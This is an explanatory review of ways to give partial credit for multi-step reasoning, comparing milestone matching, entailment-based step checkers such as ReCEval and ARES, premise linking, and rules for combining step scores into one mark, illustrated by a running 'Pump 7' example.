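When a solution consists mostly of calculations, a grader can check it for the expected numbers. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of engineering problems generated by 150 short, expert-written programs. Each program picks realistic values, writes the question and computes a full reference solution, so the grader has the exact value of every intermediate result. Results not already given in the question are called milestones, and a response's coverage is the share of milestones it reaches.

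A program counts a milestone as reached if the response states its value to within 0.5%, allowing for a change of units. If the program finds no match, a language model judges whether the response reached the result in some other form. The language model had to judge 11% to 24% of milestones, depending on which model wrote the responses.

The milestones in the lamp problem would be 336, 300 and 25. The candidate reached the first two, so its coverage is 2/3. Real wrong answers often reach some of the milestones too. Wrong answers from the four weakest of the eleven models that Gull and colleagues tested stated 46% to 59% of the milestones, when coincidence would explain at most 17.5%. So on these problems, answer grading loses a good deal of information about how much a candidate got right.

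#### Six designs compared with expert labels

Gull and colleagues tested six ways of evaluating a derivation before choosing one. Five language models, none of them among the eleven, each answered 60 problems. Three engineers then labelled every step and milestone in each of the 300 responses, along with the final answer and the soundness of the overall reasoning.

| Design | How it works | Result |
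|---|---|---|
| Step matching, related judges | Matches response steps to reference steps, with a panel of models from the same families as some of the models tested judging some of the unmatched ones | Step-matching score of 0.379 with two judges |
| Step matching, outside judges | The same, with judges from other families | Step-matching score of 0.378 with three judges |
| Process reward models | Three trained models score each step, and a score below 0.5 counts as an error | For the best model, 54% of error flags were right, but only 25% in responses with right answers |
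| Milestones alone | Looks for the reference's intermediate values | F1 of 0.926 for milestones |
| Milestones and arithmetic | Also recomputes each calculation shown | In responses with right answers, 82% of arithmetic flags were right, and they caught 43% of the wrong steps |
| Milestones and a judge | A model rules on milestones that matching missed | F1 of 0.958 for milestones |

The final evaluator combines the three milestone designs with a check of the final answer and a model's review of individual steps. The two F1 figures come from separate measurements, so the gap between them only approximates the judge's contribution. Most of the settings were chosen using the same 300 responses, which may inflate the results slightly.

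The experts' verdicts on overall soundness did not help in choosing between designs, because final-answer correctness predicted those verdicts with an AUROC of 0.974. Gull and colleagues therefore compared the designs on steps and milestones.

When errors are rare, even a model that ranks steps fairly well can raise mostly false flags. The best process reward model ranked steps with an AUROC of 0.825, yet three out of four of its flags in responses with right answers were false. No threshold made even 80% of those flags correct.

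In this study, experts found 178 wrong steps in responses with right answers, but 175 were calculation errors, so almost none were unsupported steps like S3 in the Pump 7 chain. A method could therefore do very well on these responses without being able to detect such a step.

### Coverage and the Pump 7 chain

A reference solution to the Pump 7 problem needs only two steps:

- R1: Pump 7 passed the April pressure test (P5).
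- R2: It is certified (R1, P6).

The candidate never mentions the test, but S4 states R2. The chain therefore contains one of the two reference steps, and its coverage is 0.5.

Coverage ignores any step that isn't in the reference, so it doesn't penalize the bad step S3 or give credit for the valid steps S1 and S2. All the credit comes from S4, which the candidate reached through S3. Half marks therefore don't reflect the error in S3, even though they may seem about right for a chain with a correct answer and one bad step.

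The score also depends on how the grader lists the reference's contents. R1 only repeats a fact given in the problem. If the grader left out given facts, as Gull and colleagues do with given values, only R2 would remain, and the same chain would get full marks.

#### A valid route can lose marks

If the problem had a seventh fact, that every pump with a new valve has a pressure gauge, S3 would follow from S2 and that fact. The whole chain would then be valid once S3 cited the new fact. Its coverage would still be 0.5, the same as for the invalid chain, because the reference solution still relies on the April test.

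This happens with real solutions too. In one problem from the engineering benchmark, a fluid has velocity components u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and the task is to find the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at the point (1.3, 1.1). The reference solution computes two derivatives at that point, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. A model instead simplified the general formula to 3x and substituted x = 1.3. It got the same answer by a valid method but stated only one of the three milestones, so its coverage was 1/3.

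The judge correctly marked the other two values as "not needed" for this response. Gull and colleagues still gave no credit for milestones with that label, because the judge applied it too readily. In a test with 88 altered values that the responses had not stated, the judge marked 22 as "not needed". But withholding credit can penalise a response for skipping milestones it didn't need. When experts reviewed milestones that the judge had marked as missing, about a third of their readings found that the response's route didn't need them.

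A grader can reduce the problem by comparing the candidate with several reference solutions, or with a marking scheme that allows for different proofs. This only helps if someone has thought of the candidate's route in advance. The organisers of the 2013 contest avoided part of the difficulty by removing questions that had several unrelated correct answers, but a grader of open-ended reasoning can't remove such questions.

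#### A stated result can gain marks without a derivation

Now consider a different candidate, working from the original six facts:

- G1: Pump 7 passed the April pressure test (P5).
- G2: It is painted green.
- G3: It is certified, since green pumps are certified (G2).

This chain includes both R1 and R2, so its coverage is 1. Its argument is worse than the first candidate's because none of the facts are about paint, but it happens to include the right test before the right conclusion. Miracle Steps benefit in the same way, since a remembered intermediate value gets as much credit as a derived one.

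Replacing coverage with F1 would penalise steps that match nothing in the reference, but it could still score an invalid argument far above a valid one. In the green pump chain, an invalid argument about paint, two of the three steps match and they cover the whole reference, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The first candidate's chain, about valves and gauges, has a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of about 0.33, and it would score the same if the seventh fact made it valid.

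Milestone matching has the same weakness because it compares only values. It ignores the order of the steps and whether one depends on another. To see how much this matters, Gull and colleagues took 60 clean responses and misstated one rule in each without changing any numbers. One response, to a water-flow problem, gave the hydraulic radius as P/A, the channel's wetted perimeter divided by its cross-sectional area, instead of the correct A/P. The calculation beside it still divided the area by the perimeter and correctly got 0.864 metres, so the milestone matched.

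None of the automatic checks caught any of the 60 misstated rules. Language models did better when asked to judge the altered step directly, but the best of the four, Grok 4.6, caught only 22. The benchmark's own judge caught 16 of the 51 for which it returned a verdict, and it missed the hydraulic radius.

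## Partial credit by checking whether each step follows

A grader can also work without a reference solution and give a step credit if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. Valid alternative routes then no longer lose marks. Given the extra fact about new valves and gauges, the candidate's Pump 7 chain would earn full marks instead of half. The green pump chain would lose marks for its argument about paint.

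Most methods of this kind share a basic procedure:

1. Split the chain into claims.
2. Choose the premises for each claim.
3. Give the premises and the claim to an entailment model, or ask a general language model whether the claim follows.
4. Keep the probability of entailment as the step's score.

For S1, the premises would be P1 and P3 and the claim would be "Pump 7 was inspected in March". A good entailment model might return 0.97. For S3, with S2 as its only premise, it might return 0.2. The grader then needs a rule, such as taking the lowest score or the average, to turn these numbers into one mark.

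### ReCEval

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a detailed version of this procedure, which treats a reasoning chain as an informal proof. A program splits each sentence into short claims, roughly one for each verb with its subject and object. It then uses word order and sentence structure to identify the step's premises and conclusion. Written out in full, S3 has two premises (Pump 7 has a new valve, and new valves come with gauges) and one conclusion (Pump 7 has a gauge).

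ReCEval calculates three kinds of score for a step. Write c for the step's conclusion. The first formula tests whether c follows from the premises inside the same step:

within-step score = P(the step's own premises entail c)

The score is low if the premises don't settle whether the conclusion c is true. Prasad and colleagues chose this strict standard so that invented conclusions would lose credit. People often leave out premises that seem obvious, so Prasad and colleagues also offer a looser version that measures how much the premises help a language model produce the conclusion.

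The next formula compares c with everything that came earlier:

consistency score = 1 − the highest value of P(r contradicts c)

Here r stands for each problem sentence and each earlier conclusion in turn, so one strong contradiction brings the score close to zero.

The last one measures whether the step helps:

information gain = log p(answer | this step and all earlier ones) − log p(answer | earlier steps only)

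If a language model gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.5 before a step and 0.8 after it, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. A step that only repeats an earlier one should have a gain close to zero. In EntailmentBank, a set of multi-step explanations, 73% of the human-written chains had a positive gain at every step. Among chains to which Prasad and colleagues had added a useless step, only 35% to 39% did.

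Information gain uses the candidate's own answer, which may be wrong. A bad step towards a wrong answer can therefore have a high gain, so this score measures relevance but is a poor measure of soundness.

#### How S3 gets through

S3 would do well on all three scores even if the entailment model made no mistakes. Its own premises entail its conclusion, because one of them is "new valves come with gauges". None of the six facts contradicts the conclusion that the pump has a gauge. That conclusion also makes "yes" easier to predict because, by P4, every pump with a new valve and a gauge is certified.

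The within-step score doesn't test a step's premises, so a candidate can make almost any conclusion follow by inventing a suitable premise, provided the conclusion doesn't contradict anything earlier. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They assume that the problem and the chain contain all the knowledge needed to judge a step, and warn that their scores may not suit inferences that rely on a lot of implicit knowledge.

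### No contradiction is a weak standard

"Pump 7 is painted green" contradicts none of the six facts, so its consistency score would be close to 1.

Prasad and colleagues measured how much this matters by planting errors in EntailmentBank chains, one at a time. They used Somers' D, which shows how well a score separates flawed chains from sound ones. Take every pair made up of one chain with the error and one without it. D is the share of pairs in which the flawed chain scores lower, minus the share in which it scores higher. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0. On their development data, the two checks compared as follows:

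| Planted error | Entailment within the step | No contradiction with earlier information |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented content) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Negation | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Swap (parts of the chain trade places) | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The contradiction check is excellent at finding negated claims but nearly useless for finding invented ones, which unsupported steps resemble much more closely.

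An earlier set of scores, *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), has the same weakness. *ROSCOE* lists nine kinds of reasoning error and provides a suite of scores, several of which a grader can use without a reference solution. But its "logical inference" scores use only the probability of contradiction, either between two steps or between a step and a sentence of the problem. When Prasad and colleagues tested these scores on planted errors, the results were 0.82 for negations and 0.20 for hallucinations.

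ROSCOE also includes scores that compare meanings numerically and are higher when a step resembles a sentence in the problem. These did better on hallucinations (0.62) but worse on negations (0.40), which makes sense because a claim and its negation are usually about the same things.

Checking for contradictions only between pairs of sentences can also miss errors. In the earlier Einstein example, the wrong year of death conflicts only with his birth year and age taken together.

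### Planted errors and real ones

On the test data, ReCEval's best correctness score reached 0.89 for planted hallucinations and 0.39 for swaps. If there are no ties, 0.89 means the flawed chain scores lower in about 19 of 20 pairs, and 0.39 means it does so in about 7 of 10.

The results were much worse on chains that language models had written. Prasad and colleagues used existing human ratings of chains from GSM8K and from DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs of text.

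| Chains | Hallucination | Logic error | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, planted errors | 0.89 | not tested | not tested |
| GSM8K, written by a model | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| DROP, written by a model | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A D of 0.36 means that about 68% of pairs of chains that people rated differently are ranked in the right order, and a D of 0.22 means about 61% are. Both improve on ROSCOE's best scores of 0.28 and 0.20, but they are still far too low for dependable marking.

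Some of the fall from 0.89 to 0.36 comes from testing ReCEval against overall quality, which depends on several things at once, including arithmetic, which ReCEval was not designed to check. The score also drops in the hallucination column, which is a fairer comparison. A planted hallucination is the only error in its chain, whereas a real one may occur alongside several other mistakes and probably fits its surroundings better because the same model wrote both.

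The published figures are also somewhat inflated, because Prasad and colleagues report the highest correlation among several variants of their score for each type of error. A grader who had to pick one variant in advance could expect to get slightly lower correlations.

Planted errors generally seem easier to identify than natural ones. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) asked models to label the steps of maths solutions as correct or as containing some type of error. On GSM8K, GPT-4o averaged 75% accuracy on solutions with planted errors, but only 54% on solutions in which a model had made its own mistakes. A checker's score on planted errors is therefore best read as an upper estimate of its performance in use.

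Splitting the chain badly also lowers accuracy, so some apparent errors in judging entailment are really errors in splitting. ReCEval's score for planted swaps was 0.38 when each sentence counted as a step, 0.28 when each small claim did, and 0.13 when the whole chain was a single step. Using premises and conclusions from EntailmentBank's own reasoning trees, instead of the program's guesses, raised the within-step entailment score for swaps from 0.37 to 0.54.

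### Checking the premises too

To catch S3, a grader has to check the step's premises as well as the inference from them. Entailer, a question-answering system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2022, has a language model judge whether each premise is true and whether the premises together entail the conclusion. That is better than accepting the premises without checking them. But if the model judges that new valves usually come with gauges, it will still accept S3.

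A stricter rule requires every premise to come from the problem or from an earlier conclusion. *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) labels whether each step is grounded, meaning that it meets this rule, and whether it is logically valid. A step that is both is sound. S3, written out with its two premises, is valid but not grounded.

Their dataset has 1,409 reasoning chains with 5,194 steps, from four collections of logic and science problems. Some chains came with the original problems, and the researchers planted errors in those. Three language models wrote the others. The annotators, who were also the authors, agreed on 98.6% of the labels, compared with roughly 80% in the 2005 entailment contest. Agreement was probably higher because logical validity leaves less to personal judgment than "most likely true", and because many of the problems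 use simple artificial language.

On chains that LLaMa2 wrote for FOLIO, a set of logic problems in natural English, the final answer was a very poor guide to whether the steps were valid. The rule "if the answer is right, accept every step" had a Somers' D of 0.02. The only possible answers in FOLIO are yes, no and uncertain, so a model can easily guess the right one.

#### A tendency to accept too much

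Sadeddine and Suchanek then tried several ways of checking validity automatically, including direct entailment judgments like those in ReCEval, and concluded that the direct method was "too generous". On the same LLaMa2 chains, an entailment judge built on LLaMa3-8B, a small 2024 model, accepted 95% of the valid steps, but only 60% of the steps it accepted were valid. About half of all the steps were valid, so the judge must have accepted roughly two-thirds of the invalid ones.

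A specialised entailment model was stricter, accepting 69% of the valid steps and, by the same calculation, about 28% of the invalid ones. Neither model is accurate enough to award marks, though a newer and larger judge might well do better.

The experiment closest to the Pump 7 case used ProofWriter, a collection of proofs in very simple sentences. One version negated a premise or conclusion, and another deleted a premise, which left a conclusion without enough support. Of the steps that the LLaMa3 judge accepted, 95% were valid in the negation version and 78% in the deletion version. Combined with the reported shares of valid steps, these figures imply that the judge accepted about 5% of invalid steps in the negation version and 24% in the deletion version. Again, the judge missed deleted premises much more often than contradictions.

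Checkers probably accept some steps that don't follow because they use outside knowledge. In one example, the premises are that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete, and the conclusion is that Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. A checker that combined an entailment model with logical rules accepted it because the entailment model classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing "Djokovic is a professional tennis player". Sadeddine and Suchanek suspect that the model had learned who Djokovic is during training.

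Groundedness was easier to check than validity in their experiments. Lee and Hockenmaier found something similar in published results on REVEAL, a 2024 benchmark of commonsense reasoning chains. REVEAL added a direct comparison of one entailment model with general language models on both tasks. The entailment model did well at checking whether a step agreed with its source, but on validity it was more than 10 points behind the language models. Comparing a claim with a single source is close to what entailment models learn to do, whereas a valid inference often combines several premises.

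### Which premises the judge sees

Even a perfect entailment model would need someone to choose its premises. For example, the right-hand column shows what happens to S4, the claim that Pump 7 is certified, when the judge makes no mistakes but the problem leaves out P5 and P6, the two facts about the April test.

| Premises for S4 | Original problem | Without P5 and P6 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem and all earlier steps | Follows | Follows |
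| The problem alone | Follows | Doesn't follow |
| The problem and the sound steps, S1 and S2 | Follows | Doesn't follow |
| S4's cited premises: S2, S3 and P4 | Follows | Follows |

Without P5 and P6, nothing in the problem shows that the pump is certified. A judge that treats all earlier steps as premises still accepts S4, because it takes the gauge in S3 as established, so only S3 loses credit. In a long chain, one invented claim could support twenty later steps, and the chain would still earn nearly full marks.

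Showing the judge only the problem avoids this, but the judge then has to work out each claim from scratch. For the last line of a long calculation, that can mean solving the whole problem in one go.

#### Keeping only the sound steps

Judging each claim on the problem and the steps already found sound is a compromise between these two. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, turn this into a method called Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability, or ARES. The difficulty is that an entailment model rarely returns exactly 0 or 1, so it may be unclear whether a step is sound enough to keep. ARES deals with this by chance:

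1. Start a premise set with the facts of the problem. Each fact has a given probability of being sound, normally 1, and goes into the set with that probability.
2. Take the next step in the chain. The entailment model returns p, the probability that the current premise set entails it. Record p.
3. Add the step to the premise set with probability p, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Continue to the end of the chain.
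5. Repeat the whole process N times. A step's score is the average of its recorded values of p.

Take the Pump 7 chain without P5 and P6, and suppose that S1 and S2 always stay in the set. The entailment model gives S3 a probability of 0.2, so S3 enters the set in about a fifth of the runs. Suppose also that S4 gets 0.95 when S3 is there and 0.05 when it isn't. Then:

score for S4 = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

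A judge that always included S3 would have scored S4 at 0.95, but ARES lowers a step's score when the step relies on doubtful claims.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. For a chain of m steps, choose a margin ε and a small probability of failure δ. If

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every step's average is within ε of the value that endless repetition would give. For ten steps, 265 runs are enough to put all ten averages within 0.1 with 90% probability. In practice, the program saves a lot of work by reusing the entailment model's verdict whenever the same premises and claim come up again.

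The theorem's guarantee limits only the error from using a finite number of runs, not the entailment model's own errors. If the model wrongly gave S3 a probability of 0.9 every time, ARES would estimate that 0.9 very precisely. You and colleagues accept that the scores are only as good as the entailment model.

#### Where ARES helps

You et al. built an artificial dataset, ClaimTrees, to test how well different methods handle errors that spread to later steps. Each problem gives a starting fact and a list of rules between abstract symbols, such as "H3 → AZ". They remove one rule from the list. If a chain still uses that rule, the step that uses it is unsound and everything after it loses its support.

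In one chain, a step uses the missing rule "AZ → SG" to derive SG. The next step applies a real rule, "SG → C6", to derive C6. A judge that saw all the earlier steps gave the derivation of C6 a score of 1.00, and ARES gave it 0.00.

With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps) of 0.903 across the dataset. A language model that judged the whole chain at once scored 0.628, and a judge that used all the earlier steps as premises scored 0.491. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 0.89 or above, while the other methods dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4.

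The advantage almost disappeared on more natural reasoning. On PRMBench, a set of maths solutions with modified steps, ARES scored 0.640 and the whole-chain judge 0.643. On DeltaBench, which has long model-written chains, ARES scored 0.708 and the judge that used all earlier steps scored 0.699. You et al. attribute this to errors spreading less in these chains and to annotators not always labelling the later steps as errors. If so, the benchmarks can show little benefit from tracking how errors spread, even if there is one.

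The choice of entailment model made more difference. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ARES fell to 0.498 on DeltaBench, below the 0.579 scored by the simpler method of judging each step from the problem alone. Qwen3-4B often labelled claims as entailed even when they were not, so ARES kept many steps it should have dropped.

ARES also has a limit that a better entailment model wouldn't remove. In the original Pump 7 problem, with P5 and P6 back in place, ARES would drop S3 and still give S4 a high score, because the April test proves that the pump is certified. That score is right if it measures whether the claim is established, but it is too generous as partial credit for the candidate's reasoning, because the candidate never used the test.

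#### Linking each step to its premises

The alternative is to judge S4 on the premises the candidate used and record what is wrong with them. Mukherjee and colleagues do this with premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC), in which a language model reads the chain and links each step to the earlier steps it depends on.

By their definition, a premise set must be enough to verify the step, and removing anything from it must make the step impossible to verify. This works well for a valid step, but S3 has no such set, because nothing in the chain is enough to verify it. A program has to link S3 to whatever the candidate seems to have had in mind.

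Next, one check looks for calculation errors within each step alone, and another tests whether the step is consistent with its linked premises. If the step passes both, a program follows its links back and labels it an "accumulation error" if it depends on a faulty step. Under this scheme, S3 would be an error of its own and S4 would be an accumulation error, whether or not the problem contained P5 and P6. A grader can then decide how much credit to deduct for an inherited error.

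The larger models found the links fairly reliably. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B found 98% of the correct premises, and 81% of those it named were correct. Missing a premise does more harm than adding an extra one, because a valid step can look unsupported without it. Asking for all of a step's premises at once worked better than asking about each pair of steps separately, because with separate questions the models tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly.

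Mukherjee and colleagues compared this method with a judge that saw the whole chain so far. The table gives the share of steps that each approach labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole chain | Llama 3.1 70B, linked premises | GPT-4o, whole chain | GPT-4o, linked premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Contains its own error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
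| Inherits an error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

When given the whole chain, both models labeled nearly all the correct steps as correct but missed most of the inherited errors. With the linked premises, they caught many more of these errors but misjudged some more of the correct steps. Small models lost much more accuracy on correct steps. On GSM8K solutions with right answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 65%.

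Part of the gain on inherited errors comes from giving the judge less to do. The whole-chain judge had to recognise inherited errors and label them correctly. With linked premises, the judge only had to find the original errors, and a simple program labelled the inherited ones. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing the judge less text, although the better results on steps with errors of their own suggest that less text also helps.

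OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels for premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 of these by hand and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. This much disagreement is acceptable for measuring a jump from 12% to 57.5%, but faulty labels could easily account for differences of a few points between methods.

#### Using only retrieved evidence

Some models search for documents as they reason, which gives a grader another source of premises. In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) judge each claim against the retrieved text and not the model's earlier claims, so an invented claim can't support the next one.

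Their checker first uses a language model to test whether the step and the retrieved page are each about the right subject. It then picks out a short quotation that bears on the claim, and an entailment model compares the two. If the quotation entails the claim, the step passes. If it contradicts the claim, the checker reports a "contradicted claim". A neutral result counts as a "missing bridge", meaning the evidence is relevant but insufficient. Evidence about the wrong thing is labeled "irrelevant evidence". S3 would be a missing bridge, since the facts are about the right pump but don't settle whether it has a gauge.

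In this design, an intermediate step passes if the page is about the right subject but the language model finds no suitable quotation, so an unsupported claim could get through. The checker also tests one passage at a time when it looks for support for a final answer in earlier searches. It could therefore reject a sound conclusion like "Pump 7 is certified" if P5 and P6 came from different documents, as neither is enough alone.

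Ji and colleagues tested StepGap on 181 human-labeled steps from 82 questions. Its F1 for finding gaps was 72.0, compared with 70.1 for a version that used a language model at every stage and 61.7 for an entailment model alone. They treat the first two scores as statistically indistinguishable. They favor StepGap because removing any of its parts lowers the score, while removing three of the four parts they tested in the language-model version raises it, which suggests that those parts were compensating for each other's errors.

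Even an F1 of 72.0 is below the roughly 74 that a checker would get by flagging every step, since 59% of the steps had a gap. Ji and colleagues warn about this problem for a different measure, which counts whether a checker finds any gap in a question with a wrong answer, but the problem also affects their step-level score. Only nine of the 181 steps had a missing bridge, the type of gap closest to S3, and the human annotators agreed much less about those than about the other two types.

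## Turning step scores into one mark

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns a chain's step scores into a single mark. Depending on the rule, the same four step scores can earn the Pump 7 chain about a quarter of the marks or about four-fifths.

### Four common rules

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the scores of a chain's n steps, each between 0 and 1. The most common rules are:

- Mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n
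- Minimum: the lowest of the n scores
- Product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- Share before the first failure: (k − 1) ÷ n, where step k is the first to score below a chosen threshold (if no step does, the mark is 1)

Taking the mean of the step scores treats steps like separate exam questions, so a good step makes up for a bad one. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, the mean is the expected share of valid steps, whether or not the steps depend on one another. But a high share of valid steps doesn't guarantee that the conclusion has any support.

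The product of the step scores estimates the probability that every step is valid, and Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as this probability. Multiplying is correct if errors occur independently, or if each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier steps are valid.

The minimum, which Prasad and colleagues use in ReCEval, fits the opposite case, in which the steps are either all valid or all invalid. It is also an upper limit, since a chain can't be more likely to be valid than its weakest step.

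Scoring by the share of steps before the first failure gives no credit for anything after an error. One reason to stop there is that later steps are hard to mark. After a mistake, a candidate may follow a correct process with wrong numbers, or reach the right numbers by a wrong process (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026).

### Scoring the Pump 7 chain

Suppose a checker gives S1 to S4 the invented scores 0.97, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.96, and the threshold for failure is 0.5. The table also shows two variations. In the first, a lenient checker gives S3 0.85. In the second, S3 scores 0.30 again, but the candidate inserts six restatements of known facts before it, each scoring 0.99.

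| Rule | Original chain | Lenient score for S3 | Six restatements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer grading | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.795 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.265 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Share before first failure | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

All four rules deduct marks for S3, but answer grading does not. The deduction is smaller under the mean, which spreads the loss over the whole chain, than under the minimum or the product, where S3's score largely determines the mark.

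For a chain this short, it makes little difference whether the errors are independent. The four chances of error add up to 0.82, so the probability that all the steps are valid is at least 0.18. It is at most 0.30, the probability that the weakest step is valid. The product and the minimum both fall in that range.

The lenient column shows how much every rule relies on the checker. When S3 scores 0.85, no rule detects the gap in the chain. The minimum rises most, from 0.30 to 0.85, and the share before the first failure goes from half marks to full marks because S3 has crossed the threshold.

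#### Filler

The restatements are sentences like "Pump 7 is in the east wing", which repeats P3. They are valid but do nothing to support S3, yet they raise the mean from 0.795 to 0.91, almost as much as the lenient checker's mistake did. Training a model on the mean would therefore reward it for padding its answers.

The share before the first failure rises too, but only because the filler comes before the gap. If the candidate had put the six restatements after S3, the share would have fallen to 0.20. *Reasoning-Intensive Regression* (2025) uses this rule in a prompt for GPT-5 to mark maths solutions from 0 to 10. Under the prompt, correct restatements count as steps if they "constrain the solution", so at least some repetition could earn marks.

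*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier reward that uses the same share only for solutions with wrong answers, marking them by how far they went before the first error. Any solution judged correct gets 1, so the Pump 7 chain would still get full marks if the judge looked only at the answer.

#### Length

Multiplying the step scores keeps filler from raising the mark, but it can also penalize careful work. A chain of thirty steps that each score 0.97 gets 0.40, and with 44 such steps it would score slightly below the original Pump 7 chain. A candidate who writes out every line of algebra could score lower than one who skips most of them.

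The assumption of independence also matters much more here. The probability that all thirty steps were valid would be 0.10 if no two errors ever occurred together, and 0.97 if the errors always occurred together.

Taking the nth root of the product gives the geometric mean, which removes the penalty for length. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, compares it with several other rules, including the share of passing steps and the position of the first error. The geometric mean was best or nearly best at choosing one solution from eight. But it again rewards filler. The Pump 7 chain scores 0.72 without the restatements and 0.87 with them.

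#### One bad judgment

If the mark is the minimum step score, adding filler can't raise it, and there is no built-in penalty for length. However, using the minimum defeats most of the purpose of partial credit. The lamp candidate, who did two steps correctly and then made a division error, would get almost nothing, the same as someone who got every step wrong.

Using the lowest step score as the mark also makes the whole mark depend on one judgment, which may be mistaken. Suppose a checker wrongly fails 2% of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent. A valid chain of thirty steps would have a 45% chance of containing at least one false failure, and that failure would set the mark. So a grader has to choose between letting valid filler steps make up for a missing link and letting a single noisy score remove the credit for every other step.

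### The best rule depends on what the scores mean

Researchers usually compare aggregation rules by using them to pick one solution from many and checking its final answer. The differences on that test are often small. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of answers right on MATH with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly ahead of the minimum but adopted the minimum because one error is enough to invalidate a proof.

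The meaning of the step scores matters more. Some process reward models are trained on how often continuations of a step reach the right answer, so each score estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that multiplying such estimates makes no sense. Suppose a solution has a 60% chance of ending in the right answer after each of three steps. Multiplying the three scores gives about 22%, although the chance is still 60%.

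For these models, using the last step's score worked much better than using the product or the minimum. For models trained on human labels or on another model's verdicts, the product and the minimum worked better. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already found that the last score did poorly with a model trained on human step labels and much better with models trained on automatic labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) also got its best results from the last score, and noted that this amounts to using a process reward model as an outcome reward model.

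The last score is a poor way to give partial credit, though it may be a good way to pick answers. In the Pump 7 chain, the mark would be 0.96, the score for S4, and S3 wouldn't affect it. The selection tests can't reveal this problem because they check only answers.

#### Between the mean and the minimum

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use a formula that can be set anywhere between the two rules. Applied to separate steps, with eₜ = 1 − pₜ as the probability of an error at step t, it is:

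mark = 1 − (w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ), where wₜ = exp(eₜ/α) ÷ [exp(e₁/α) + … + exp(eₙ/α)]

The weights w add up to 1, and the steps most likely to be wrong get the most weight. A very small α gives the lowest step score, and a very large α gives the mean. The Pump 7 chain scores 0.37 when α is 0.2 and 0.70 when α is 1. Adding the restatements raises these marks to 0.46 and 0.86, so filler still helps, but less when α is 0.2.

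Jia and colleagues use the formula to train a process reward model from labels on whole chains. Each score covers the chain up to that point. With the pure worst-case rule, the model soon learned to give meaningful scores only at the end of a chain. When they derived the chain labels from human step labels, an α of 0.2 worked best and did almost as well as training on the step labels directly. But when the labels came from final answers, raising α helped on olympiad problems and hurt on grade-school ones.

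### ReasonEval's two marks

A grader can also report soundness and usefulness separately. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, did this with ReasonEval, a step scorer trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. It gives each step three probabilities:

- Positive: the step is correct and helps to solve the problem.
- Neutral: the step is correct but makes no progress.
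- Negative: the step is incorrect.

"Neutral" therefore means something very different here than it does in an entailment model. A restatement of P3 is neutral in ReasonEval's sense, while S3 should be negative, because ReasonEval requires valid steps to be free of mistakes in logic. The scores are:

step validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)

step redundancy = P(neutral)

chain validity = the lowest step validity

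chain redundancy = the highest step redundancy

Suppose S3 gets 0.25 for positive, 0.05 for neutral and 0.70 for negative. S3 and the chain then both have a validity of 0.30. If a restatement gets 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01, its validity is 0.99 and its redundancy is 0.95. Adding six such restatements leaves the chain's validity at 0.30 but raises its redundancy to 0.95, so padding counts against the candidate. But one restatement would have the same effect as six, and the validity mark still has all the drawbacks of a minimum.

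ReasonEval's validity score was much more reliable than its redundancy score. Xia and colleagues tested validity on 159 solutions with right answers, 83 of which contained a wrong step. The largest version of ReasonEval separated the flawed solutions from the others with an AUROC of 0.908, where guessing gives 0.5. On 300 solutions, half with a redundant step, its AUROC for redundancy was only 0.627, and no version did better than 0.656. They attribute the difficulty to redundancy being ambiguous. They also found that averaging the steps' redundancy scores worked slightly better than taking the highest, probably because it reduced noise, but they kept the maximum in the hope that future models would be more accurate.

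Redundancy can also reflect a harmless habit. The Abel family of models got higher redundancy scores because its solutions often began by restating the problem. A reader might welcome the restatement, and it is weak evidence of whether the rest of the solution is sound.

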